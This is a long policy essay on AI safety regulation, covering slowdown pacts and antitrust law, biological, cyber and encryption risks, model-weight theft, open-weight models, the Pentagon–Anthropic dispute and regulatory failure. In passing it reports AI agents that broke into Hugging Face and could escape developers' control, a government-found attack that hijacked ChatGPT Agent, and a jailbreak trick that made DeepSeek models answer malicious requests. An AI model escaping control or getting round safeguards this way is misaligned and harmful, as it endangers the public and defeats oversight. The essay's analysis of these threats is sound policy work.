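In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to slow automated AI development. The letter described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The signatories did not measure this pressure, but they can see company decisions that outsiders cannot, and they do not obviously benefit from asking the government to slow their own employers' work.

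Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave the same reason for wanting companies to act together. His main worries were that AI had begun to speed up AI development, and that a more capable group of agents like those that broke into Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He thought such agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed that companies continue training models but take enough time to make each one safe, with outside evaluators confirming that they had. He argued that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

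His plan begins with a step Anthropic took alone, giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. In November he proposed legislation that would require frontier developers to assess risks, accept testing and audits, and admit evaluators. They might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Every company would face the same delay, so none would lose its $150 million to another.

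Karpf replies that these proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic, because the government would require its rivals to adopt practices that Anthropic already follows. David Sacks has made a similar charge of regulatory capture. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but notes that it did not stop Anthropic from preparing to go public. A rule can benefit both Anthropic and everyone else, as the table of gains shows, so the company's interest in a rule is weak evidence for or against it. The case for a particular rule depends on whether it reduces harm enough to justify keeping out some smaller competitors.

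### Promises that depend on rivals

AI companies' safety policies reflect their worry about falling behind. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised that before doing so it would confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

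Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 contained a similar footnote, under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to build a dangerous model without adequate protection, because its own addition to the risk would be small. In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped its promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee beforehand that its safeguards were adequate, arguing that stopping alone would achieve little while competitors went ahead. Its delay of a training run later that year was therefore voluntary, and Anthropic could reverse it if a rival caught up.

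The reasoning behind such clauses holds for some dangers but not others. If a rival's chatbot already gives anyone the instructions for a weapon, a second chatbot that does so may add little harm. Accidents are different, because each company's agents can escape separately. In the running example, a company's release without a safeguard adds $200 million of expected harm, even if a rival's release has already added the same amount. A company that relaxes its precautions against accidents because a rival has done so is therefore reacting to the cost of those precautions, since their benefit has not changed.

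Such clauses can also trigger one another. If one company lowers its standard, a second may do the same, and a third can then cite both to justify lowering its own. Still, a company that says in advance that it may lower its standard is more honest than one that makes a firm promise it would break under pressure, and the government can see which promises it cannot rely on.

### Why companies cannot simply agree

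Both companies in the example would gain from a joint promise to buy the safeguard, but American competition law makes such a promise risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts condemn the worst kinds, such as price fixing and agreements to limit output, without considering justifications. They judge most others by the *rule of reason*, which asks whether an agreement harms competition overall. Anyone who proves that an illegal agreement harmed them can collect three times their loss.

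On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed the first lawsuit over the slowdown, suing the companies behind those products in a federal court in California. According to Huamani, they claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, largely on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly endorsed Amodei's essay. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint quotes Amodei's statement that coordination would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one.

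The subscribers will have to prove an agreement, and public support for an essay may not count as one. Courts generally allow companies to behave alike as long as each decides for itself. The subscribers accept this and do not object to a company that slows down on its own.

The objection that a joint slowdown is costly has some merit. When one company delays, its customers can go to a rival, but when all companies delay, every customer has to wait. Suppose the new product is worth $4 a year more than the old one to each of a company's 100 million customers. A three-month delay then costs them $100 million, which is more than the $60 million that the safeguard gains. If the improvement is worth only $1 a year, the delay costs them $25 million and is worthwhile. Companies deciding among themselves whether to delay would have little reason to consider their customers' loss.

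Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, is also wary of an antitrust exemption for AI companies. He said companies that want both regulation and an exemption are asking for barriers against new competitors, and that "everyone should be deeply suspicious". He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, according to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026). AI companies nonetheless approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption, which the administration dismissed as "moat-digging", according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

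An agreement among rivals can slow down safety improvements as easily as it slows down risky development. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing to hold back equipment that reduced pollution. In the 1980s makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring packed a meeting of the National Fire Protection Association to keep plastic pipes, which they claimed were a fire hazard, out of its electrical code.

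Safety is also a weak defence in court. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's ban on members bidding against one another on price. The engineers argued that price competition would produce cheap and dangerous buildings, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable. One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this ruling may stop judges from weighing the safety benefits of an AI agreement against its harm to competition.

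Most of the experts on that panel opposed an exemption by Congress but wanted guidance from the competition agencies. A company can already ask the Justice Department to state in a business review letter whether it intends to challenge a plan. Miller also argues, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. That is probably true of sharing test results or writing a common standard, but less clearly true of agreeing to slow down, because the companies would be holding back products that customers want. General guidance may take time, since the agencies were still revising guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

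Other critics think cooperation itself is the danger. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, argues in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that companies do not need to collude to share safety information, and that a cartel would escape the pressure of liability. It could do so through negligence law, for example, because companies that jointly set their industry's usual practice also influence what courts regard as reasonable care. Europe's chief competition official goes further, saying that competition in AI reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

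A waiver alone would not make companies keep an agreement. A company that broke its promise in the example would earn $150 million instead of $60 million, so to deter this a penalty has to exceed $90 million, or $180 million if inspectors catch only half the violations. Amodei regards embedded evaluators as the key to checking such promises, and cites the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. Karpf answers that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission before Ferguson, calls self-regulation by large technology companies a proven failure in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). Companies could write penalties into a contract, but courts will not enforce a contract that breaks competition law, so the government has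 to provide both the waiver and the enforcement.

Even an enforceable American agreement would not cover foreign developers. If the customers who leave during the delay switch to a Chinese company, their $150 million goes abroad. A government that considers only its own citizens then counts the same $190 million cost for the safeguard as the company does, and has the same reason to skip it. Controls on chip exports may limit how much business a Chinese rival can take. Amodei also wants the United States to seek an understanding with China, and he welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. An American company can slow down alone, but it cannot negotiate with Beijing or check that Chinese developers have slowed down too.

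## National security and where it ends

Even people who want almost nothing from government usually want it to defend the country, because defence is a public good. An air-defence system that protects one house in a city also protects the house next door, whether or not the neighbour pays.

A company that tried to sell such protection would face the same problem as the 100 million strangers who could not band together to pay for the AI company's safeguard, because people who refused to pay would be just as safe. The state can solve this problem with a tax, which would be 40 cents per person for a $40 million defence.

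Nozick held that a state may not tax some people to benefit others, so he had to explain why it may tax them to protect others. He argued that a protective agency that forbids people to enforce their own rights owes them compensation, and that the cheapest way to compensate them is to protect them too.

Courts cannot replace defence, because they deter only people they can reach. A foreign intelligence service will not pay damages, and a terrorist who expects to die does not fear a lawsuit. Customers and insurers have even less influence over an attacker. Private pressure can work only on the companies whose products the attacker uses or breaks into.

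### Biological and chemical weapons

An AI model might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon that they could not have made alone. Developers already test for this, train their models to refuse and run filters that block dangerous answers. Anthropic turned on stricter filters when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could not rule out that the model would give such a person meaningful help.

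An attacker needs only one careless developer. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models, a filter costs each of them $10 million, and all five filters together would cut the chance of a $10 billion attack from 2% to 1%. The filters would cost $50 million and reduce expected damage by $100 million. But if only four companies install them, the attacker can use the fifth company's model, and the other four will have spent $40 million without reducing the risk. A government can prevent this by requiring all five to install filters.

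Governments also have information that companies lack, such as classified records of how past weapons programmes succeeded and failed, which help testers judge whether a model's advice would work. They can also control materials. Many firms that make DNA to order voluntarily check their customers and look for sequences from dangerous pathogens, but a firm can save money by skipping these checks. A 2024 American framework for such screening covered only buyers with federal research funding.

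In *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (2025), Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, told a House subcommittee that AI had made biological weapons easier to build while defences had not kept up. He concluded that only the federal government should regulate frontier models. A developer cannot afford a separate training run for each of fifty states, so one state's rules would shape the model that everyone gets. But he thinks federal inaction does not entitle the states to step in, so if Congress did nothing, nobody would regulate the danger he describes.

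Some people who are otherwise sceptical of AI regulation make an exception for biological risks. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who writes Hyperdimensional, doubts that AI threatens human existence and opposes pauses, but he supports strong protections against AI-designed pathogens.

### Software flaws and the repair backlog

Much of cybersecurity is an ordinary private good, since a bank that secures its systems protects its own money. But attackers also use one victim's machines to reach others. In 2016 attackers took over poorly secured cameras and routers, whose owners lost almost nothing, and used them to make Twitter, Netflix and other sites unreachable for hours.

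Suppose repairing a server would cost a firm $15,000 in staff time and downtime. Leaving it unrepaired exposes the firm to $10,000 of expected loss and everyone else to $30,000. The repair is worth $40,000 to society, but the firm skips it because its own expected loss is less than the cost of the repair.

AI has greatly increased the number of software flaws that need fixing. By mid-November 2026, public records listed more than 100,000 vulnerabilities for the year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, a share that has barely changed, so the number of exploited flaws has probably also doubled, to about 1,400.

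AI is finding software flaws faster than people are fixing them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reported VulnCheck's count of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger of AI discoveries. Maintainers had fixed 217, about 4% of the total, and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 that they had not fixed. Some of the reports were probably recent, and maintainers may be working on them. But an AI model can find a flaw in minutes, while a person usually has to check the report, write a fix and make sure it breaks nothing else. That person is often a volunteer whose free software thousands of companies use.

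Publishing the fix also creates a danger, because attackers compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw. Anyone who is slow to install the update is then worse off than before.

The government's Gold Eagle clearinghouse coordinates some of this work, and paying for repairs would arguably fit within a minimal state's duty of defence. If each repair cost $5,000, fixing all 4,866 flaws would cost about $24 million, though getting everyone to install the fixes would cost far more. Other tasks belong to the state alone. In January 2024 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had, with a court's permission, deleted Chinese hackers' software from hundreds of privately owned American routers. A company that did the same to a stranger's router would break anti-hacking law.

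### The encryption findings

Encryption protects bank transfers, medical records and military messages by relying on mathematical problems that nobody can solve quickly. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on such problems. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. VandeHei likens the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime.

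The public learned of it on 2 December 2026. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, called the discoveries a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information. In a joint notice the same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

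Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that the companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly reported them. They did not name the affected algorithms and will not publish their methods. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, reported that the companies had also restricted access to the research. They now plan to switch their own systems to newer encryption, which the weaknesses don't affect, in the first half of 2027. The switch had been several years away.

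This is one of the better examples of companies handling a national danger responsibly. Neither company named a law requiring it to look for the weaknesses or report them. But they had unusually strong reasons to cooperate, because their own systems rely on the same encryption and the NSA was watching. The public can't check how well they guard the findings.

Secrecy also delays others for only a limited time. Suppose two companies stop, but three other groups carry on, each with a 20% chance of making the same discovery within a year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 49%. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others can. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser made a similar argument in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), supporting careful disclosure but opposing a slowdown in research. The officials worried that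 China might steal the results, which is a good reason to limit access even if the research continues.

The lasting solution is for everyone to change their encryption, and companies need the state's help to do it. A federal agency published the new standards in 2024, and anyone can use them for free. Both ends of a connection have to support the new method, so a firm that switches early gains little until others follow. The government can require its own departments and suppliers to switch, so that other firms that switch have someone to connect to.

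The NSA's two roles can conflict, since a weakness that endangers Americans also helps the agency read foreign messages. In 2017 hackers published an attack tool stolen from the NSA, and within weeks others used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England. The agency had known about the underlying flaw in Windows for years before it warned Microsoft.

### Stolen models and exported chips

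A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it, and can remove its safeguards. Developers guard their weights because they are valuable, but not as closely as the country might want. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $1 billion in sales and cost everyone else $9 billion, and that spending another $40 million on security would cut the chance of theft from 2% to 1%. On average, the extra security would save the developer $10 million and everyone else $90 million, so the developer doesn't buy it.

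RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) judged that a company would probably need the government's help to withstand the most capable state attackers. That help can include staff vetting and intelligence about who is attacking, neither of which a company can buy.

Export controls pursue the same aim by limiting the computing power that rivals can use. A chipmaker that sells to a rival army's supplier earns the profit, while the whole country bears the risk. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. Chinese developers got round this by renting chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 therefore requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*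 (2026). The Business Times, relying on unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, expects the gap between its major releases to double if it loses access to these data centres entirely. This suggests that the controls have some effect.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, doubts that any lead in AI lasts. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Those figures come from a ranking based on users' votes, which may not reflect differences that matter to an army. He argues mainly against dropping American safety rules to stay ahead of China. If a lead lasts only months, he says, it is not worth a permanent loss of safety.

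### Models that nobody can recall

An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Such models are cheap, outsiders can study them, and a business can run one without sending its data to anyone else. They also spread power, since no single company can switch them off.

That last advantage makes them hard for private mechanisms to handle. A company that runs its own model can withdraw it after the first sign of trouble. Suppose a dangerous product has a 2% chance of causing a $10 billion disaster in each year of use. If its developer withdraws it after one year, the expected harm is $200 million. If copies stay in use for five years, the expected harm is about $1 billion, and the developer can do nothing to reduce it.

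Lawsuits over harm done with these models fail for several reasons. A user who ran the model on a private computer may have left no records. The developer may be in China or be a small laboratory with little money. The developer can also argue that someone else removed the safeguards, which a skilled user can do at little cost. Insurers can't control how the models are used either, because they can't inspect thousands of unknown users, and cancelling the developer's policy doesn't remove existing copies.

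The state can do more before a model's release than after it. It could require tests of the most capable models while only the developer has the weights. Some people suspect that such rules are really meant to give the state control. One reader of Hyperdimensional argued that controlling AI amounts to controlling information, and asked for regulations that would not in effect ban open models. This concern is fair for rules on ordinary models, since most of them add little danger, but weaker for a model that could guide someone through building a weapon, because a mistaken release could not be undone.

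### Government testing

The American government does much of its testing at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements in August 2024 that gave it access to their models before release. In 2025 its testers found an attack that took control of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaw within one business day. CAISI also tested open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. With a common trick for getting around safeguards, the most secure one answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

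A public tester has advantages over METR or Gray Swan. It can use classified knowledge, it can warn one developer about an attack it saw on another, and no AI company pays its staff. But it may face political pressure, and an agency that wants American companies to win has a reason to be harder on Chinese ones. Even so, the DeepSeek gap is too large to dismiss as bias.

Voluntary access leaves the developer free to ignore the results, but in practice the government may have more influence. VandeHei reports that the NSA has privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models. Companies that fear a regulator or hope for a contract may treat a private request as an order. When the government acts through private requests, outsiders have no published rule to read or decision to challenge in court.

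### Does an accident count?

All these dangers involve someone who means harm, but many of the worst AI scenarios do not. Suppose a foreign army's hackers, a developer's own escaped agents, or a fault in software that every bank uses could each cause $10 billion of damage. How much government action a supporter of "national security only" will accept depends on which of these they consider national security threats.

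| What counts as national security | AI dangers this covers | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| Attack by a hostile state or group | Weapons, cyberattack, theft of weights | Test models for weapons help, control exports, share intelligence |
| Loss of control of a powerful AI system as well | Runaway agents | Also inspect developers' internal tests and limit automated AI research |
| Any accident that could kill many people or halt the economy as well | Failures in hospitals, banks and power grids | Also license most important uses of AI |

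On the second reading, the minimal view permits most of what Amodei and other supporters of regulation want. On the first, it leaves out even the largest accidents, including any caused by agents like those that broke into Hugging Face. People defending a system against a break-in can't tell at first whether the intruder is a spy, a thief or a runaway agent, so the government needs much the same defences against all three. This is a strong practical argument for the second reading.

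The economic reason for public defence also applies to escaped agents, because protection against them benefits everyone whether or not they pay, just as protection against hackers does. Unlike hackers, however, the company that built the agents is usually within reach of the courts, at least for damage it can afford. Someone who trusts liability could therefore accept public action but limit it to cases where the possible damage exceeds what the developer could pay.

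The third reading is harder to limit. Frazier assigns the federal government authority over whatever affects the country's economic and political stability, which could include a bank run or a wave of job losses. Abiri lists AI-generated disinformation as a security threat, alongside weapons and uncontrollable AI. A state that polices all of this is no longer minimal, and to police disinformation it has to decide what is true. A reader of Hyperdimensional feared "national-security capture", in which officials cite national security to review AI models before any harm has happened.

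### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The fear has some basis. The American military had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company for up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop its restrictions on Claude. He threatened otherwise to declare the company a *supply chain risk*, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or to invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth ordered the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, a ban the government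 later conceded had no legal basis.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on 27 August that the designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's criticism. The first law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin read it as aimed at covert acts, not at a supplier who openly insists on contract terms. She found that officials had written their justification one business day after Hegseth announced his decision, and that Anthropic could not access its models once the military had installed them. She also noted that the threat to use the Defense Production Act treated the company as essential to national security, not as a danger to it.

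The second law refers to "any person" rather than an adversary. On 25 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the military unsure whether Claude would work when needed. He held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not to punish it for its opinions.

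CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the ruling depended heavily on the meaning of "manipulate". The majority took it to mean skilfully operating or controlling something, so a company's actions could make it a risk whatever its motive. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read the word alongside "sabotage" and concluded that Congress had meant deceptive, subversive acts. She warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk simply by being able to enforce restrictions that the department finds unreasonable.

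The Pentagon has a reasonable point that an army needs to know its tools will work, and nobody in either case disputed that it may choose another supplier. It is harder to explain why the Pentagon needed a sabotage law to do so. Anthropic gave the court evidence that the designation could cost it between hundreds of millions and billions of dollars, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

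That kind of threat changes a company's decisions about safety. Suppose the $40 million safeguard in the running example is a restriction that officials dislike, and keeping it carries a 20% chance of a designation that costs the company $500 million. The safeguard's expected cost rises to $140 million. Even a company that would pay for all the harm it caused would now drop it, because the safeguard saves only $100 million in damages.

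On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in November. Morse thinks the court will probably grant it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

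Someone who wants a small government but fears runaway AI therefore has good reason to distrust the phrase "national security" in a statute. Congress could instead name the dangers, such as AI help with biological weapons or agents that escape a developer's control, and specify how much harm triggers each power. Courts would then have a definition to apply, and it would not cover a company that merely refused a contract term.

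## What public intervention gets wrong

A government that requires the AI company to install the $40 million safeguard cuts the chance of the $10 billion disaster from 2% to 1%. This prevents $100 million of expected harm, so people end up $60 million better off. If the government instead requires a measure that achieves the same reduction but costs $150 million, people end up $50 million worse off. A minister could defend either rule on the grounds that it makes the product safer.

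To tell the two rules apart, officials need to know how large the disaster would be, how far each measure cuts its probability and what each measure costs. If good and bad measures are equally common and officials can't distinguish them, requiring them all gains an average of $5 million per rule. If inspections and paperwork cost more than that per rule, the programme would be a government failure.

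### What officials don't know

The company knows the cost better than any official and may exaggerate it. If it would bear none of the harm, it saves $40 million by persuading the regulator that the safeguard costs $150 million. Officials also tend to overestimate costs. Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson compared forecast and actual costs for 28 regulations, mostly American environmental and workplace rules. The forecasts were too high for 14 rules and too low for 3, partly because some rules achieved less than officials had planned.

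Officials have more trouble estimating the risk. If the safeguard cuts the chance of a $10 billion disaster by 0.3 percentage points instead of one, it prevents only $30 million of expected harm, $10 million less than it costs. But the company has no record of AI accidents on that scale either, so officials' ignorance of the odds is a weaker reason to leave the decision to the company than their ignorance of the cost.

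The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research group that favours light regulation, argues that the term "AI" leads to mistakes because it covers factory quality control, medical diagnosis and video generators, and a single rule for all of them will forbid useful things and miss harmful ones. ICLE would rely on existing laws against fraud, discrimination and unsafe products. It cites a company that paid $365,000 to settle claims that its recruiting software automatically rejected older applicants. Existing law covered that case, but the intent requirement in American hacking law shows that it has gaps. ICLE's objection to broad rules is also weaker against a rule that covers only a handful of frontier developers.

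Dean Ball has doubts about public intervention even though he expects AI to become far more capable than people. In a September 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he put the chance of such superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90%. But he thought nobody yet knew what form the technology would take or what its economics would be. Future models might learn by reading ever longer inputs or by changing their own weights as they work, and Ball thinks each would need a completely different kind of governance. He argued that imposing a guess on millions of people requires more confidence than betting on it privately.

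### Rules that age

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, which appeared 19 months later. Legislators added such rules before passing the act in 2024. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems by up to 16 months, partly because the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready.

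The act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Ball expects such thresholds to become outdated. He would instead identify companies by their research spending, which they already track carefully because it is tax-deductible.

Old rules can also block products that regulators did not foresee. American car standards were written for human drivers and require, for example, a foot-operated brake. In January 2018 General Motors asked for an exemption for a self-driving car. ICLE reports that the regulator took 15 months to ask for public comments and still had not decided when the company withdrew its request in 2020.

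Medical software had a similar problem, since a diagnostic program that improves with use might need a new review for each improvement. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now lets makers describe planned changes and then make them without returning for approval. ICLE also recommends setting expiry dates for AI rules and basing standards on results, such as whether a vehicle stays in its lane. Regulators can use these remedies to keep rules from going out of date so quickly, at least where someone can measure the results.

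### Capture by large companies

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed airlines to fly between American states, is a clear case of officials protecting incumbents. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications from new airlines to run scheduled flights and approved none of them. In 1978 Congress passed a law ending the board's control of routes and fares.

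David Sacks sees the same danger in the legislation that Amodei outlined in November 2026. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he called it "regulatory capture". "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," he wrote, especially when a lab sells a single model family. He said the plan would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses use.

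Amodei had answered the general charge in August, saying that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). California's SB 53 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million. According to an archived copy of his post at The Code, Amodei also wants the government to test frontier models more strictly than others, and wants a slowdown to hold back only the best models while rivals catch up.

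This answers most of Sacks's objection, provided Congress limits the law to frontier developers. A business that adapts a small model for its own accounts department would then have no obligations under it. But Amodei published only an outline, and legislators and lobbyists would shape the final bill. Start-ups also dispute that revenue thresholds free them from these burdens, according to Lawfare. For example, a large customer that must document its own use of AI may demand the same documents from a small supplier.

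Companies can also capture a government to avoid rules. The headline of Kahn (2026), *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, describes one case. Leading the Future, a campaign group that spends heavily on elections and says it supports a national framework for AI, had $31 million at the end of the second quarter, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Because of the risk of capture, industry support alone is not a good reason to trust any policy, including a policy of doing nothing.

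### Fixed costs and small companies

Sacks's point about fixed costs holds for many rules, even if it doesn't fit Amodei's plan well. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists duties in an Anthropic proposal, including a risk report at least every six months and an independent evaluator. If such duties cost $10 million a year, they would take 0.6% of revenue for the company in the running example, 2% for a company with $500 million in revenue and 50% for a start-up with $20 million.

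The safeguard itself may also be a bad investment for a small company. Suppose a start-up's product carries the same 2% risk but has one million customers instead of 100 million, so a disaster would cost $100 million. The safeguard still costs $40 million but prevents only $1 million of expected harm, so requiring it would cause a net loss of $39 million. Exempting the start-up would therefore benefit society as a whole, not just the company.

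That reasoning fails if harm doesn't grow with the number of customers. One escaped agent or one downloadable model without safeguards could do as much damage from a small laboratory as from a large one. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about small models for this reason. A revenue threshold suits harm to customers better than this kind of harm to outsiders.

Forecasts made before the EU's AI Act passed differ widely on what it would cost. A 2021 study for the Commission put the cost of complying at €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus several thousand euros for verification. A company without a quality management system would have to spend another €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the act, included that setup cost when it calculated that a small business could lose 40%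 of its profit. The study team replied that many companies already have such a system.

Rebecca Janßen and colleagues found that after Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018, about a third of the apps in Google's store left and the arrival of new apps fell by half. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% within a week of the law taking effect and mostly kept the biggest ones, which made the market 17% more concentrated. Most of that effect had faded by the end of 2018, though it persisted in advertising. Neither study measured the value of better privacy, and some of the apps that left may have been the ones misusing people's data.

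ICLE's *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium* uses figures like these to argue for a pause in new state AI laws. It cites a projection from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, that a patchwork of state privacy laws would cost more than $1 trillion over a decade. The foundation assumed that all fifty states would pass their own law, so the figure is closer to a worst case than a forecast, and it concerns privacy rather than AI.

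ICLE also cites a study in which regulation acted like a 2.5% tax on profits and reduced innovation by 5.4%. The figures match work by Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen on French labour rules that apply once a firm has 50 employees. They found that firms just below the limit innovated less, apparently because growing would bring them under the rules. Exempting smaller firms can therefore discourage innovation, as can the rules themselves. An AI company approaching $500 million in revenue could in principle hold back too, though few would give up growth to save 2% of revenue.

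### Political incentives

Officials can ignore benefits much as companies ignore harm to strangers. Suppose the product in the running example is worth $500 million to the company and its customers. With the safeguard in place, releasing it leaves people $360 million better off after subtracting the $40 million cost and the $100 million of expected harm. But an official who cares only about blame will reject it, because voters will blame her if she approves it and the disaster happens, while hardly anybody will notice the lost $500 million if she refuses.

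Drug regulation is the standard example. Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs fell by more than half after a 1962 American law required makers to prove that their drugs work. Patients who die waiting for a drug rarely know they were waiting for one, so this harm is less visible than the harm a bad drug causes. Congress passed the law after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad, although an FDA reviewer had kept it off the American market under the old rules. The number of new drugs also fell in Britain, though less sharply, so the law explains only part of the American decline.

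Nuclear power shows the same asymmetry. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that replacing the lost electricity, mostly with coal, cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year, largely through deaths from air pollution. But regulation is not to blame for all of nuclear power's problems. A 2020 study in *Joule* found that safety rules explained only part of the rise in the cost of American reactors' containment buildings, which more than doubled between 1976 and 2017.

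Overcautious officials have already limited the government's use of AI in small ways. ICLE reports that the departments of Energy and Veterans Affairs banned staff from using generative AI tools while the White House wanted agencies to adopt them. Without clear guidance on low-risk software, some officials chose the option that was safest for themselves. ICLE cites research in which users of such tools save an average of 2.2 hours a week.

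Ball expects workers protecting their jobs to be a stronger political force. He told Wiblin that therapists, screenwriters and teachers' unions will use safety rules for this purpose, and that a central AI regulator would attract them all. He pointed to laws that already block AI mental health services. A legislator can support such a law because therapists know that AI threatens their income, while people who might have used a cheap chatbot don't know what the law denies them. Some of these laws may still be right, given the lawsuits over chatbots and suicide, so each needs judging by its effects.

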